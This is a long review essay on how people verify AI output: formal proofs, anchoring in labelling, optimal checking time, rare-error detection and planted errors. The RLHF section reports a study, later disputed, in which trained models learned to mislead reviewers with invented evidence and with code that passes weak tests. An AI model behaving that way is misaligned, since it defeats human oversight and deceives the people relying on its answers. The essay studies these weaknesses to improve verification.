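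In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a 2023 interview with the podcast host Filan, Leike proposes having another AI model point out possible flaws, because people will miss important bugs if they have to examine everything themselves. He says evaluation is still easier than generation, assuming this assistant finds all the bugs. He also says that knowing when people can trust the assistant is an open problem.

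When a check finds few errors, the result can be hard to interpret. Tim Gehrunger, in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), describes a study in which an AI model looked for counterexamples to the main theorems of recent mathematics papers. It reported major errors in about 6% of 656 papers from January 2025 to July 2026, but in only two of 137 papers (1.5%) from the following two months. Gehrunger thinks that some authors had already run an AI check and corrected what it found. He adds that a model may also have more trouble finding errors in arguments written by AI. The error rates alone can't show whether the papers improved or the check got worse.

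### What a formal proof settles

A mathematical proof is a witness for a claim about infinitely many cases, and it can be checked without going through them. Proofs written for people skip steps that the author considers obvious, and a referee has to fill them in. In a formal proof, written in a language such as Lean, every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a program checks them all. An author can write "sorry" in place of a step, but Lean flags the gap. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, describes a system that formalised seven theorems from two papers with no such gaps.

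In October 2026, OpenAI's models used this method on the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 conjecture about how sharply waves can focus. Roughly, it states that a wave can focus to an extreme degree only briefly, so the focusing is much weaker at a typical moment. The models proved it in every dimension. The proof also settles two other central conjectures, including the Kakeya conjecture, which mathematicians had proved in three dimensions only in 2025. OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and a Lean version the next day, and published both on 26 October with *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

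A person can be sure that the theorem is true without following the argument, by confirming that the final statement in Lean, along with the definitions and assumptions it relies on, expresses the conjecture. This part is usually far shorter than the proof. The difference in length is even greater for the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture related to prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge got Anthropic's models to prove in November. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading one line per second without a break would take about 200 days.

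Someone still has to read the short part, the theorem's statement, carefully. Lean's natural numbers start at zero, and subtraction stops there, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A theorem about differences can therefore be true in Lean and false in ordinary arithmetic. Someone may also make a hard conjecture trivial by forgetting a condition, such as that the numbers in a sequence must all be different, and Lean will accept a correct proof of the trivial version.

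Such mistakes are likely to be more common among solved problems than among problems in general. *OEIS Open* (2026), which tests language models on conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences, points out that a wrongly formalised conjecture is probably easier to resolve than a correctly formalised one. Suppose 50 of 1,000 conjectures are wrongly formalised, and a model resolves half of those but only a tenth of the others. It then resolves 25 wrongly formalised conjectures and 95 correctly formalised ones, so the wrongly formalised ones make up about 21% of those resolved, compared with 5% of the full set.

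The real share can be much lower. In an earlier project that *OEIS Open* cites, people reviewed all 44 conjectures that an AI system had resolved and found none wrongly formalised. If the reviewers missed nothing, the true rate is unlikely to be above about 7%.

Reviewers may not have enough time to do this for a large release. On 6 October, OpenAI published papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found that 42% came with a complete Lean proof, but that four days later nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech et al. consider normal for research at this level.

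### Right answers to the wrong question

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, shows how often an answer can be correct without solving the intended problem. The researchers used Gemini on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open. Gemini wrote its answers in ordinary mathematical prose, so Lean could not check them. An AI check narrowed them down to 212 candidates, and human experts graded 200 of these.

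| Experts' grade | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but not an answer to the intended problem | 50 | 25% |
| Correct answer to the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

The experts rejected two-thirds of the answers that had passed the AI check because the mathematics was wrong. A formal proof would have exposed those errors. Of the 63 answers with sound mathematics, 50 solved a different problem from the one Erdős meant. A formal proof would not have exposed these if the formal statement had contained the same misreading. To notice the misreading, a reader has to know what would have made the problem interesting to Erdős, and the wording in the database may not include that.

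The experts also had to check whether the 13 answers were new. Eight of the problems already had a solution in the literature. Feng and colleagues first counted one of these eight as a novel solution, then reclassified it within a week of publishing the study. The other five seem to be new, though the experts could have overlooked an article with an earlier solution. Feng and colleagues conclude that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

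Thirteen out of 700 does not measure how often Gemini could prove open conjectures, because some of the problems were no longer open and the experts did not grade answers that the AI check had screened out. The study also dates from January 2026, and later models have solved much harder problems. More capable models should produce fewer flawed proofs, but people will still have to check whether a proof answers the intended question and whether the result was already known.

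### Papers that are easier to write than to referee

Journals and conferences have to make these checks for every submission. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, received about 800 papers in each of the past two years. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. The committee feared that it could no longer discuss the papers properly and that speakers could not answer basic questions about their own work.

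For its 2027 meeting, STOC limits each author to five submissions and publishes all submissions with the authors' names. Authors and reviewers may use AI but must disclose it. Every paper needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides but not to give the talk. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

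The video moves some of the work from referees to authors. Twenty minutes of explanation may reveal that an author does not understand a proof that would take days to check. But the video measures the author's understanding, not the proof's correctness. An author can explain a flawed proof well, and someone who doesn't understand a correct, AI-generated proof may explain it badly. Rejecting the correct proof is a false alarm if the conference only wants true theorems, but STOC also wants speakers who can discuss their results.

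Even with these rules, which the committee calls experiments, STOC lists 1,665 submissions for 2027, about twice as many as before. There might have been more without the limit. If three of the committee's 99 members read each paper, each member would have to read about 50.

### Work without a formal checker

Most work has no equivalent of Lean, often because nobody can write down exactly what a good result is. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth argues that many things in his house are probably bad in ways he did not think to look for when he bought them. This casts doubt on Leike's smartphone example, because a buyer can tell which phone seems better in the shop but may not know which will be better to own.

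In the comments, Wentworth says that choosing the best refrigerator for his long-term values is not a problem in NP, since he can't define those values well enough to check even a supposed proof that one is best. Another commenter objects that it isn't a computational problem at all, because nobody can describe even a slow procedure for solving it. If so, comparisons with NP don't show whether the choice is easy or hard to check. Wentworth's comments on software suggest an intermediate case, in which tools can check code against a formal description of what it should do, but writing the description can take as much work as writing the code.

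Without a formal checker, people have to compare the work with their own idea of a good result, and they may lack the information to do so. In the same comments, Wentworth gives the example of a paper about inflammation during skull surgery. A reader can look for signs of manipulated statistics but can't tell from the paper alone whether its result is correct. Seeing the outcome may not help either. If 100 people each build one part of a product and the product fails at launch, the person who built one connector can't tell whether the connector caused the failure without a large and expensive investigation.

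Researchers can still measure part of people's ability to judge such work. In his 2023 talk, Leike proposes taking a real answer from an AI model, adding a subtle flaw, and showing reviewers either the original or the altered version at random. Because the researchers know what they changed, they can count how often reviewers find it, even if nobody can say how good the original was. But the result applies only to the kind of flaw they added. Leike acknowledges that the flaws people introduced in an early trial with summaries may not have been hard to find.

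## How seeing a proposed answer changes the judgement

In Leike's proposed test, reviewers always see an answer. Just seeing an answer can change what people conclude, even in a task as simple as naming the animal in a photograph. Someone asked "Is this a terrier?" may say yes, even though they would have given a different answer to "What is this?"

### How ImageNet got its labels

The creators of ImageNet, the photo collection used in several of the experiments above, only asked people yes-or-no questions. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure. The creators chose the classes of object, entered the names of each class into search engines and collected the resulting pictures. The search term became each picture's proposed label. Online workers then saw a description of one class and a grid of these pictures, and selected every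 picture that contained such an object, ignoring anything else in it. A picture entered the collection if a convincing majority selected it.

The workers who labelled ImageNet therefore judged labels that a search engine had proposed, without knowing what the other classes were. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, but a worker who saw a small, rough-haired dog under the heading "Norfolk terrier" had no reason to think of the Norwich terrier, which looks much the same.

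Tsipras and colleagues re-examined 10,000 of the pictures that researchers use to test models, ten from each class. For each picture they gathered about 14 possible labels, the official one and others taken from the top five guesses of ten models. They showed workers each label on its own, as in the original procedure, and counted how many accepted it. For nearly 40% of the pictures, workers accepted some other label at least as often as the official one. Even when a picture seemed to contain only one object, they often accepted several labels, sometimes as many as ten.

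Workers' approval of a label is therefore weak evidence that it is the best one. But 40% of the official labels are not necessarily wrong. More than a fifth of the pictures show objects from two or more classes, so several labels can be right, and some classes are nearly synonyms, such as "rifle" and "assault rifle".

The researchers then took the labels that workers had accepted most often, usually fewer than five per picture, and showed them together to a new group of workers. These workers chose one label for each object and identified the main object. They settled on far fewer labels. Part of the drop occurred because each worker could give an object only one label, but workers who were guessing would still have spread their choices over several labels.

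Seeing the alternatives shows people how precise the answer has to be. A worker shown only "Norfolk terrier" may take it to mean "that sort of dog", but adding "Norwich terrier" prompts them to look for a difference, which they can find in the ears. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) had workers reassess ImageNet's test pictures with up to eight labels on the screen at once. Their examples include a feather boa officially labelled "quill" and a school bus officially labelled "passenger car", labels that sound plausible until the better one appears beside them.

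An example shows how the search engine's errors survived checking. Suppose a search for "Norfolk terrier" returns 100 pictures, of which 20 show Norwich terriers. Workers accept 95% of the Norfolk terriers and 90% of the Norwich terriers. The collection then gains 94 pictures, of which 18 are wrong, so checking reduces the share of errors only from 20% to 19%. The same workers would have removed almost every picture of a cat. They filter out gross errors, but the number of near misses in the collection depends mostly on how many the search returned.

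The behaviour of models fits this account. Tsipras and colleagues found pairs of classes that workers could not tell apart. Models distinguished some of these pairs well, probably because the search had returned the right pictures for each class. On other pairs, no model did much better than chance, probably because the search had mixed up the two classes and the workers had not separated them.

Models can also learn biases from the search. In 650 of the 2,156 pictures with several objects, most workers chose a main object other than the official one. For example, they might choose the military uniform where the official label is "pickelhaube", the spiked helmet. Models still predicted the official label far more often than if they had picked one of the objects at random. Learning these biases raises their test scores but may not help with pictures from elsewhere.

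Beyer and colleagues found that the official labels had become a poor standard for the best models. They looked at pictures where their new labels supported either a model's answer or the official label, but not both. For recent models, the new labels supported the model's answer more often. However, the workers who made the new labels were again judging proposed labels, most of which came from models, so this comparison may favour the models somewhat.

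### Correcting a program's draft

In many projects, people correct a complete draft produced by a program. This exposes them to anchoring, the tendency of a judgement to move towards a value the person has already seen. Unlike in automation bias, the value can come from any source, including another person.

Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, measured this effect in grammatical analysis, where the task is to identify each word's part of speech, the word it depends on and the relation between the two. In "you need help", for instance, "help" depends on "need" and is its object. Programs called parsers do this automatically, and researchers often build the reference answers for testing parsers by having people correct a parser's output. An influential project in 1993 had found that correcting a program's output was faster than working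 from scratch and gave more consistent, higher-quality results.

Five students with months of experience analysed 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. For each sentence, one student wrote an analysis from scratch and a second corrected it. A third corrected the output of the Turbo parser, and a fourth corrected the output of the RBG parser. The reviewers did not know whether a draft came from a person or a program. This produced three sets of reference answers, and the researchers scored both parsers against each set. The table shows how often a parser got both the dependency and the relation right.

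| Draft behind the reference answers | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| A student's analysis | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo's output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| RBG's output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The two parsers score equally well against answers made by correcting a student's draft, but each scores higher than the other against answers made by correcting its own output. Turbo's apparent errors fell by 39% when the answers were made by correcting its draft instead of a student's. Each parser also scored better when the answers were made by correcting the other parser's draft, because the two parsers share some tendencies that people working from scratch don't have.

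Higher scores could also mean that the drafts helped people find better answers. To test this, the fifth student compared the three versions wherever they differed, without knowing where each came from. The judges preferred the version that began with a student in 57% to 64% of the disagreements. When a reviewer had approved something that only one parser proposed, they preferred the student's version 74% to 85% of the time. When both parsers had proposed the same thing, they were split almost evenly. The drafts therefore did harm mostly by leading reviewers to accept mistakes peculiar to one parser.

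To prevent passive approval, the form put a mark on every line that reviewers had to delete if they agreed with the whole line, but the anchoring still appeared. The comparison may understate the anchoring, because the reviewers of the students' analyses were also correcting a draft, and they left about 95% of it unchanged.

### Suggestions from language models

Language models can draft labels for almost any text, so many more projects can now work this way. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested the practice with 410 online workers. In the main experiment, workers read 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines and decided which of 20 themes each excerpt contained. Some workers saw GPT-4's suggestions and others saw none. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

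GPT-4's suggestions saved no time. Workers took 54 seconds per excerpt without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although an extra question about the quality of the suggestions may explain the difference. Seeing the suggestions more than doubled the share of GPT-4's proposed themes that workers chose, from 40% to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. With one version of the suggestions, workers applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to 19 excerpts instead of 4, enough to change a researcher's account of why people got vaccinated.

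The researchers also graded GPT-4's answers against both sets of human answers using the F1 score, which is high when a model finds most of the right themes and adds few wrong ones. The same GPT-4 answers scored 0.47 against the answers of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against those of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions.

A task like this has no answer key, so it is unclear whether the suggestions misled people or reminded them of themes they had overlooked. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on what texts reveal about their writers, re-examined texts on which people and a language model had disagreed. For many labels, people working through large batches had missed about half of the examples, and the model had found some of these. The project still shows people the model's labels only after they have answered, to avoid anchoring them.

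In *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) found in a small pilot that showing people a model's labels saved time and caused little anchoring. Two people checked the model's labels for the emotions that 40 short Polish texts might evoke, and agreed with 70% to 80% of them. When the researchers hid the labels, agreement fell only slightly but the work took about 50% longer, so they kept the labels visible for the remaining 160 texts. Two people and 40 texts are too few to rule out a substantial anchoring effect, and the pilot was not a randomised experiment.

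A randomised study in medicine found a similar time saving. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 17 clinical research staff read cancer patients' notes and graded six possible side effects of immunotherapy. Each person graded some notes alone and others with an AI system's grades already filled in. The median time per note fell from 428 seconds alone to 242 seconds with the AI's grades, a 43.5% reduction.

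Agreement between the staff also rose sharply, from 0.22 to 0.85 for one set of notes and from 0.51 to 0.82 for the other, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Accuracy improved much less. The share of notes with all six current grades correct rose from 19.4% to 25.9%, and the share of correct individual grades rose from 80.0% to 84.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

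Researchers usually treat agreement as a sign of quality because people who work separately seldom make the same mistake. That reasoning fails when everyone starts from the same draft. Gallifant and colleagues think anchoring probably explains the rise in agreement, but they acknowledge that their study could not distinguish greater consistency from complacency. Doing so would have required measuring what people did when the system was wrong.

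In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves, and some contained errors of kinds that language models had made in earlier work. People caught 82% of the figures with a typing error, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of those from the wrong row or column. They caught only 31% of the figures that broke one of the rules for what counted as a valid answer, even though the rules were on the screen.

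People can reject the first two types of error by comparing the suggestion with the table. But they can reject a figure that is in the right place only if they understand why it doesn't count. People who lack the relevant knowledge can also reject correct figures. One correct figure seemed wrong to anyone unfamiliar with a distinction in emissions accounting, and only 21% of people accepted it. Everyone in the experiment saw suggestions, so it does not show how many of these mistakes people would have made without them.

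Half of the participants had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer wrong suggestions than the others, but also fewer right ones, and their overall accuracy was about the same. In signal detection terms, the extra work seems to have raised their threshold for rejecting a suggestion without much changing their ability to tell right suggestions from wrong ones. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those with a favourable view of it. The sceptics also rejected more right suggestions, but they were more accurate overall.

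### Why an upheld label is not independent agreement

Researchers often check a model's labels by showing them to a person and counting how many the person accepts. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) used language models to analyse public comments on proposed US federal rules. The models decided, for example, which part of a rule a comment was about and whether its main concern was economic or legal. One of the researchers checked a sample of labels from eleven steps and accepted 97 of the 102 that could be judged. The main text reports this as 95% accuracy, and the appendix adds that the researcher saw the model's label each time, so the check was "not a blind re-annotation".

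Suppose someone comments that a new fee would ruin small farms and that the agency has no legal power to charge it. The model labels the comment "economic". An annotator who sees that label will probably accept it because it is defensible, but might have chosen "legal" without seeing it. The 95% therefore measures how often annotators found a label acceptable after seeing it.

Let a be the share of items on which the annotator would have chosen the model's label independently. Let s be the chance that the annotator accepts the model's label after all on an item where they would have chosen another one. If the annotator never rejects a label they would have chosen themselves, then

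share upheld = a + (1 − a) × s

If 95% of answers are upheld, independent agreement is 95% only if s is zero. It is 90% if s is one half and 80% if s is three quarters. The check doesn't measure s, so it can't show which figure is right.

Spangher and colleagues also ran two checks in which the annotator could not see the model's label. In one, the annotator judged how the claims in 52 pairs relate and agreed with the model on 87% of them. In the other, the annotator confirmed 80% of the cases the model had labelled as a final rule borrowing wording from a comment. Both figures are lower than 95%, but most of the tasks were different, so the gap does not measure anchoring. The visible check did include seven labels for pairs of claims, and the annotator upheld all seven. If the true agreement rate were 87%, that would happen 38% of the time.

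### Training a model on approval

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a reward model based on people's ratings. This could cause the feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues warn of, in which wrong answers become more convincing instead of rarer.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens in two tasks. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one based on people's ratings of such arguments and the other on users' general preferences between chatbots. In the other task, a model wrote programs. There were too few human ratings to train a reward model for this, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem.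 This imitated the reviewers in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

New reviewers then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each question about a passage and ten minutes for each program. They approved answers from after training more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but those answers were barely more likely to be correct. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that reviewers accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the reward model for this task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the general one. For programs, the share rose by 18.3 points.

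With two possible answers, a reviewer guessing at random would have accepted only half of the wrong ones. The trained models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed simple tests and were harder to read. The three-minute time limit probably made wrong answers harder to catch. The passages were about 5,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), which is more than most people can read in that time, so reviewers had to rely heavily on the model's argument.

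Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later challenged this result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the original code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. When they fixed the bugs in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people. According to a reader's comment on the forum version, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen maintains that the setup was realistic.

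The bugs that Chandna and colleagues describe are in the training, so they do not invalidate the finding that reviewers accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. A model can therefore become more convincing without becoming more accurate. But the original experiment is no longer good evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect, and its percentages are not reliable estimates for today's chatbots. Chandna and colleagues retested only one of the three combinations of task and reward, so the other two still need a corrected test.

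## How much people check: effort, stakes and rare errors

In their experiment, Wen and colleagues gave reviewers three minutes for each question. At work, an employer may set the limit, but people often decide for themselves how long to check an answer before they use it. Checking for longer catches more errors but takes more time, so each task has a best amount of checking, which a simple model can estimate.

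### Checking as a search

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search for something that may not be there. Suppose an AI drafts a one-page brief with figures from three companies' accounts, and the draft contains an error with probability q. A person then checks it for V minutes. If there is an error, the chance of finding it in that time is

s(V) = 1 − exp(−V/κ)

where κ (kappa) is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there. If κ is five minutes, five minutes of checking finds 63% of errors, ten minutes finds 86% and fifteen finds 95%. Each extra minute adds less than the one before.

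An error that the person finds takes R minutes to repair. An escaped error costs c minutes later on, often of somebody else's time. The expected total cost of checking, repairs and escaped errors is

V + q × [s(V) × R + (1 − s(V)) × c]

and it is lowest when the person checks for

V* = κ ln(q/q†) minutes, where q† = κ/(c − R)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and q† ("q-dagger") is the error rate below which checking takes more time than it saves. If there is an error, the first minute of checking has roughly a 1/κ chance of finding it, and finding it saves c − R minutes. On average, that minute therefore saves about q × (c − R)/κ minutes, which is more than the minute it takes only if q is above q†.

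Lijo's example sets κ to 5 minutes, R to 10 and c to 600, so an escaped error wastes ten hours. This makes q† equal to 5/590, or 0.85%. The table applies the formulas to several error rates.

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Catch rate | Drafts with an escaped error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 min | 97% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 92% | 0.85% |
| 3% | 6.3 min | 72% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 15% | 0.85% |
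| 0.5% | None | 0% | 0.5% |

A model that makes errors in 1% of its drafts instead of 30% saves this person 17 minutes per draft, but just as many errors escape. This is because the person stops checking when the remaining errors are too rare to justify another minute, and that point depends on κ, R and c but not on q. A better model reduces escaped errors only once its error rate falls below q†. Making errors easier to find reduces escaped errors sooner. If κ falls from 5 minutes to 2.5, q† falls to 0.42% and half as many errors escape.

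### What over-trust costs

All of this requires the person to know q. Suppose the true error rate is 10%, but the person believes it is 1%. They check for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3, and errors escape in 8.5% of drafts instead of 0.85%. They seem to save about 12 minutes per draft, but the extra escaped errors cost about 46 minutes, for a net loss of 33.5. In general, a person who believes the error rate is m times lower than it is loses

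κ × (m − 1 − ln m)

minutes per draft, as long as they still do some checking. The formula also covers people who trust the AI too little. Someone who believes the error rate is ten times higher than it is loses only 7 minutes, so it is safer to err on the side of distrust.

A person would need to check 352 drafts of the same kind thoroughly and find no errors to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.85%, which is low enough to stop checking. Few people keep such a record for the AI systems they use.

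Lijo assumes that a draft has at most one error that matters, that repairs are sound, that the person never rejects a right answer, and that they count harm to others as fully as their own time. The exact formulas also depend on the shape of the detection curve and on the person checking for the full V minutes even after finding an error. With other curve shapes, the escape rate is no longer constant, although over-trust still never makes the work both faster and better. If the person stops at the first error, escaped errors rise slightly as the model improves, from 0.60% of drafts at an error rate of 30% to 0.84% at 2%.

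Lijo tested some of the predictions on AI reviewers rather than people. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up the figures behind a draft one line at a time, and nine lookups covered the whole brief. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each error it missed as 600, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong. When it knew the true error rate, it made either no lookups or all nine in 96% of reviews, instead of gradually checking more as the rate rose.

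As expected, the reviewer missed more errors when it over-trusted the drafter. In 40 drafts with a true error rate of 30%, it let no errors through when it was told that rate. When it was told the rate was 3%, it skipped checking in 29 reviews, and errors escaped in 22.5% of the briefs. By the time values in its instructions, it saved about 21 minutes per draft and caused 135 minutes of harm. Adding an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified did not solve the problem.

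The reviewer corrected every wrong figure it looked up, but people can also miss an error after they start checking. The experiment could not test whether missed errors stay constant as models improve, because the reviewer caught every error with nine lookups. The reviewer also had the costs in writing, whereas people usually have to guess them.

### Effort and stakes

How much people check depends on the effort and the stakes, as the model predicts. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments in which 731 people had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was wrong about one time in five. The researchers measured how often people accepted its wrong suggestions.

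Researchers varied the effort of checking an AI's suggested maze exit by changing the size of the maze and the explanation that came with the suggestion. When people saw only the suggested exit, they accepted more wrong suggestions in 25-by-25 mazes than in 10-by-10 mazes. In the largest mazes (50 by 50), people accepted fewer wrong suggestions if the AI's route was drawn on the maze, because they could see where it went through a wall. A written list of the same steps ("left, up, right") was hard to follow and did not help. In one version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong suggestion.

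The researchers varied the stakes by paying a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was higher.

These results support the direction of the model's predictions, but they do not show that people checked for the best amount of time. The participants also had an unusually good idea of the error rate, because errors were common and the practice included immediate feedback. When errors are rare, people have little experience from which to estimate the error rate.

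### Rare errors

In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the volunteers' miss rate was four times as high when 1% of the images contained a tool as when half did. They also raised fewer false alarms when tools were rare, according to Wolfe's later review, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

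In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether experts at work also miss targets more often when targets are rare. Over nine months, they slipped 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the cases the radiologists saw had cancer. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 added cases, half of which had cancer, in a single session.

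| Setting | Cases with cancer | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal work | About 1% | 30% | 20% |
| Laboratory session | 50% | 12% | 27% |

All six radiologists in the laboratory session found seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal work, so those cancers were visible. The settings differed in the share of cancers, and the radiologists also knew that the laboratory session was a study. But Evans and colleagues point out that people should, if anything, be more motivated when they believe a real patient is involved.

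In Lijo's model and in signal detection theory, too, the catch rate falls as errors become rarer, so a lower catch rate is not necessarily a mistake. In normal work, about three in 1,000 women screened have cancer. At that rate, the radiologists' threshold for raising an alarm was the best one if missing a cancer does about 270 times as much harm as a needless follow-up, which is not obviously unreasonable. The fall in d′ from about 1.8 in the laboratory to 1.4 in normal work is more worrying, because it suggests that the radiologists also became worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue. However, the difference in false alarms could be due to chance, so the size of this fall is uncertain.

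The radiologists were searching images, not checking an AI's conclusions. But someone confirming an AI's finding of "no cancer" must do much the same search, and if the AI is good, the cancers it misses will be even rarer than cancers in screening.

How often each kind of target appears also affects whether people spot it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players search luggage for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who is used to an AI's common mistakes may likewise overlook an unusual one.

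Higher stakes only partly make up for rarity. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rewards reduced the low-prevalence effect, but a target's frequency influenced people's searches more than its reward did. Wolfe writes in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* that people have little voluntary control over the effect, so reminding themselves that a rare target is important is not enough.

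### Attention during long tasks

Lijo's formula assumes that a minute of checking is as effective at the end of the day as at the beginning. Research on vigilance, the ability to stay alert while monitoring something for a long time, gives reason to doubt this. In the older vigilance experiments, signals appeared briefly, so a moment's inattention was enough to miss one. An X-ray or an AI's answer stays on the screen, so a reviewer whose attention lapses can look again, but only if they notice the lapse.

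*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 60 people who looked for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T was present in 10% of the displays for some participants and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. They were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect in most of the analyses.

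If this is right, some misses come from boredom rather than a decision that further checking isn't worthwhile. But the researchers did not control when people's minds wandered, so the study can't firmly establish that mind wandering caused the misses. Mind wandering also doesn't explain why people answered "absent" more quickly when targets were rare, since it made those answers slower.

### Planting errors on purpose

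If people miss errors because they rarely see any, one remedy is to plant some deliberately. Many countries require this in airport security. A system called Threat Image Projection inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the system immediately reveals that the threat was not real. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to take further training.

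Planted items therefore let employers measure each screener's catch rate, and they may also improve it. Wolfe's group tried seven ways of reducing the low-prevalence effect in the laboratory. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped. These bursts also raised false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) compared such bursts with planted targets spread throughout the work, as at airports. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained one. In another round, they saw 50 extra displays with feedback, either in one burst or spread out. Both methods improved detection of the real targets about equally, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Spreading out the extra displays raised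 the share with a target from 10% to 25%, a much larger change than most workplaces could make.

The improvement also depended on what the researchers planted. When people had to look for both a T and an O, planting one of the letters more often mainly helped them find that letter. Eye tracking showed that people looked more at items resembling the letter they had met most often, but did not inspect more of each display. If a company plants only wrong numbers in AI-written reports, its reviewers may get better at spotting wrong numbers but not missing conditions or invented sources.

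Becker and colleagues' last experiment suggests that planted targets work by making targets seem more common, not through the feedback alone. In Lijo's model, this amounts to deliberately making reviewers distrust the AI. Suppose 1% of drafts contain a real error, and planted errors lead a reviewer to check as if the rate were 10%. The reviewer then misses real errors in 0.08% of drafts instead of 0.85%, but takes about 11.5 minutes longer on each draft. For a reviewer who already checks the right amount, that is a net loss of 7 minutes per draft, not counting the time spent on the planted drafts. In this model, planting errors can help only if reviewers would otherwise check too little, for instance because they trust the AI too much.

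Planted items may also be no better than other uses of the same effort. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting them did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. Planted errors must also be kept out of real use, so Evans and colleagues had to give their inserted cases fictitious names and records and block them from official interpretation. A planted bug in a program would need similar safeguards. Evans and colleagues still suggest routinely using such cases to audit radiologists. If the cases are rare enough, as in their study, the measured catch rate should be close to that of normal work.

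### How much people say they check

For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. They asked those familiar with generative AI an open question about whether, why and how they check its results. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always do, and 24% said they rarely or never check.

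These are people's own descriptions of their behaviour, and many are vague. The 75% includes 28% who broadly answered "yes", so it is unclear how often they check. A quarter of those who answered said they compare results with other sources, such as websites found through a search engine. About 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. This saves time, but Kelley and colleagues warn that it fails when an answer contains only errors that are hard to notice.

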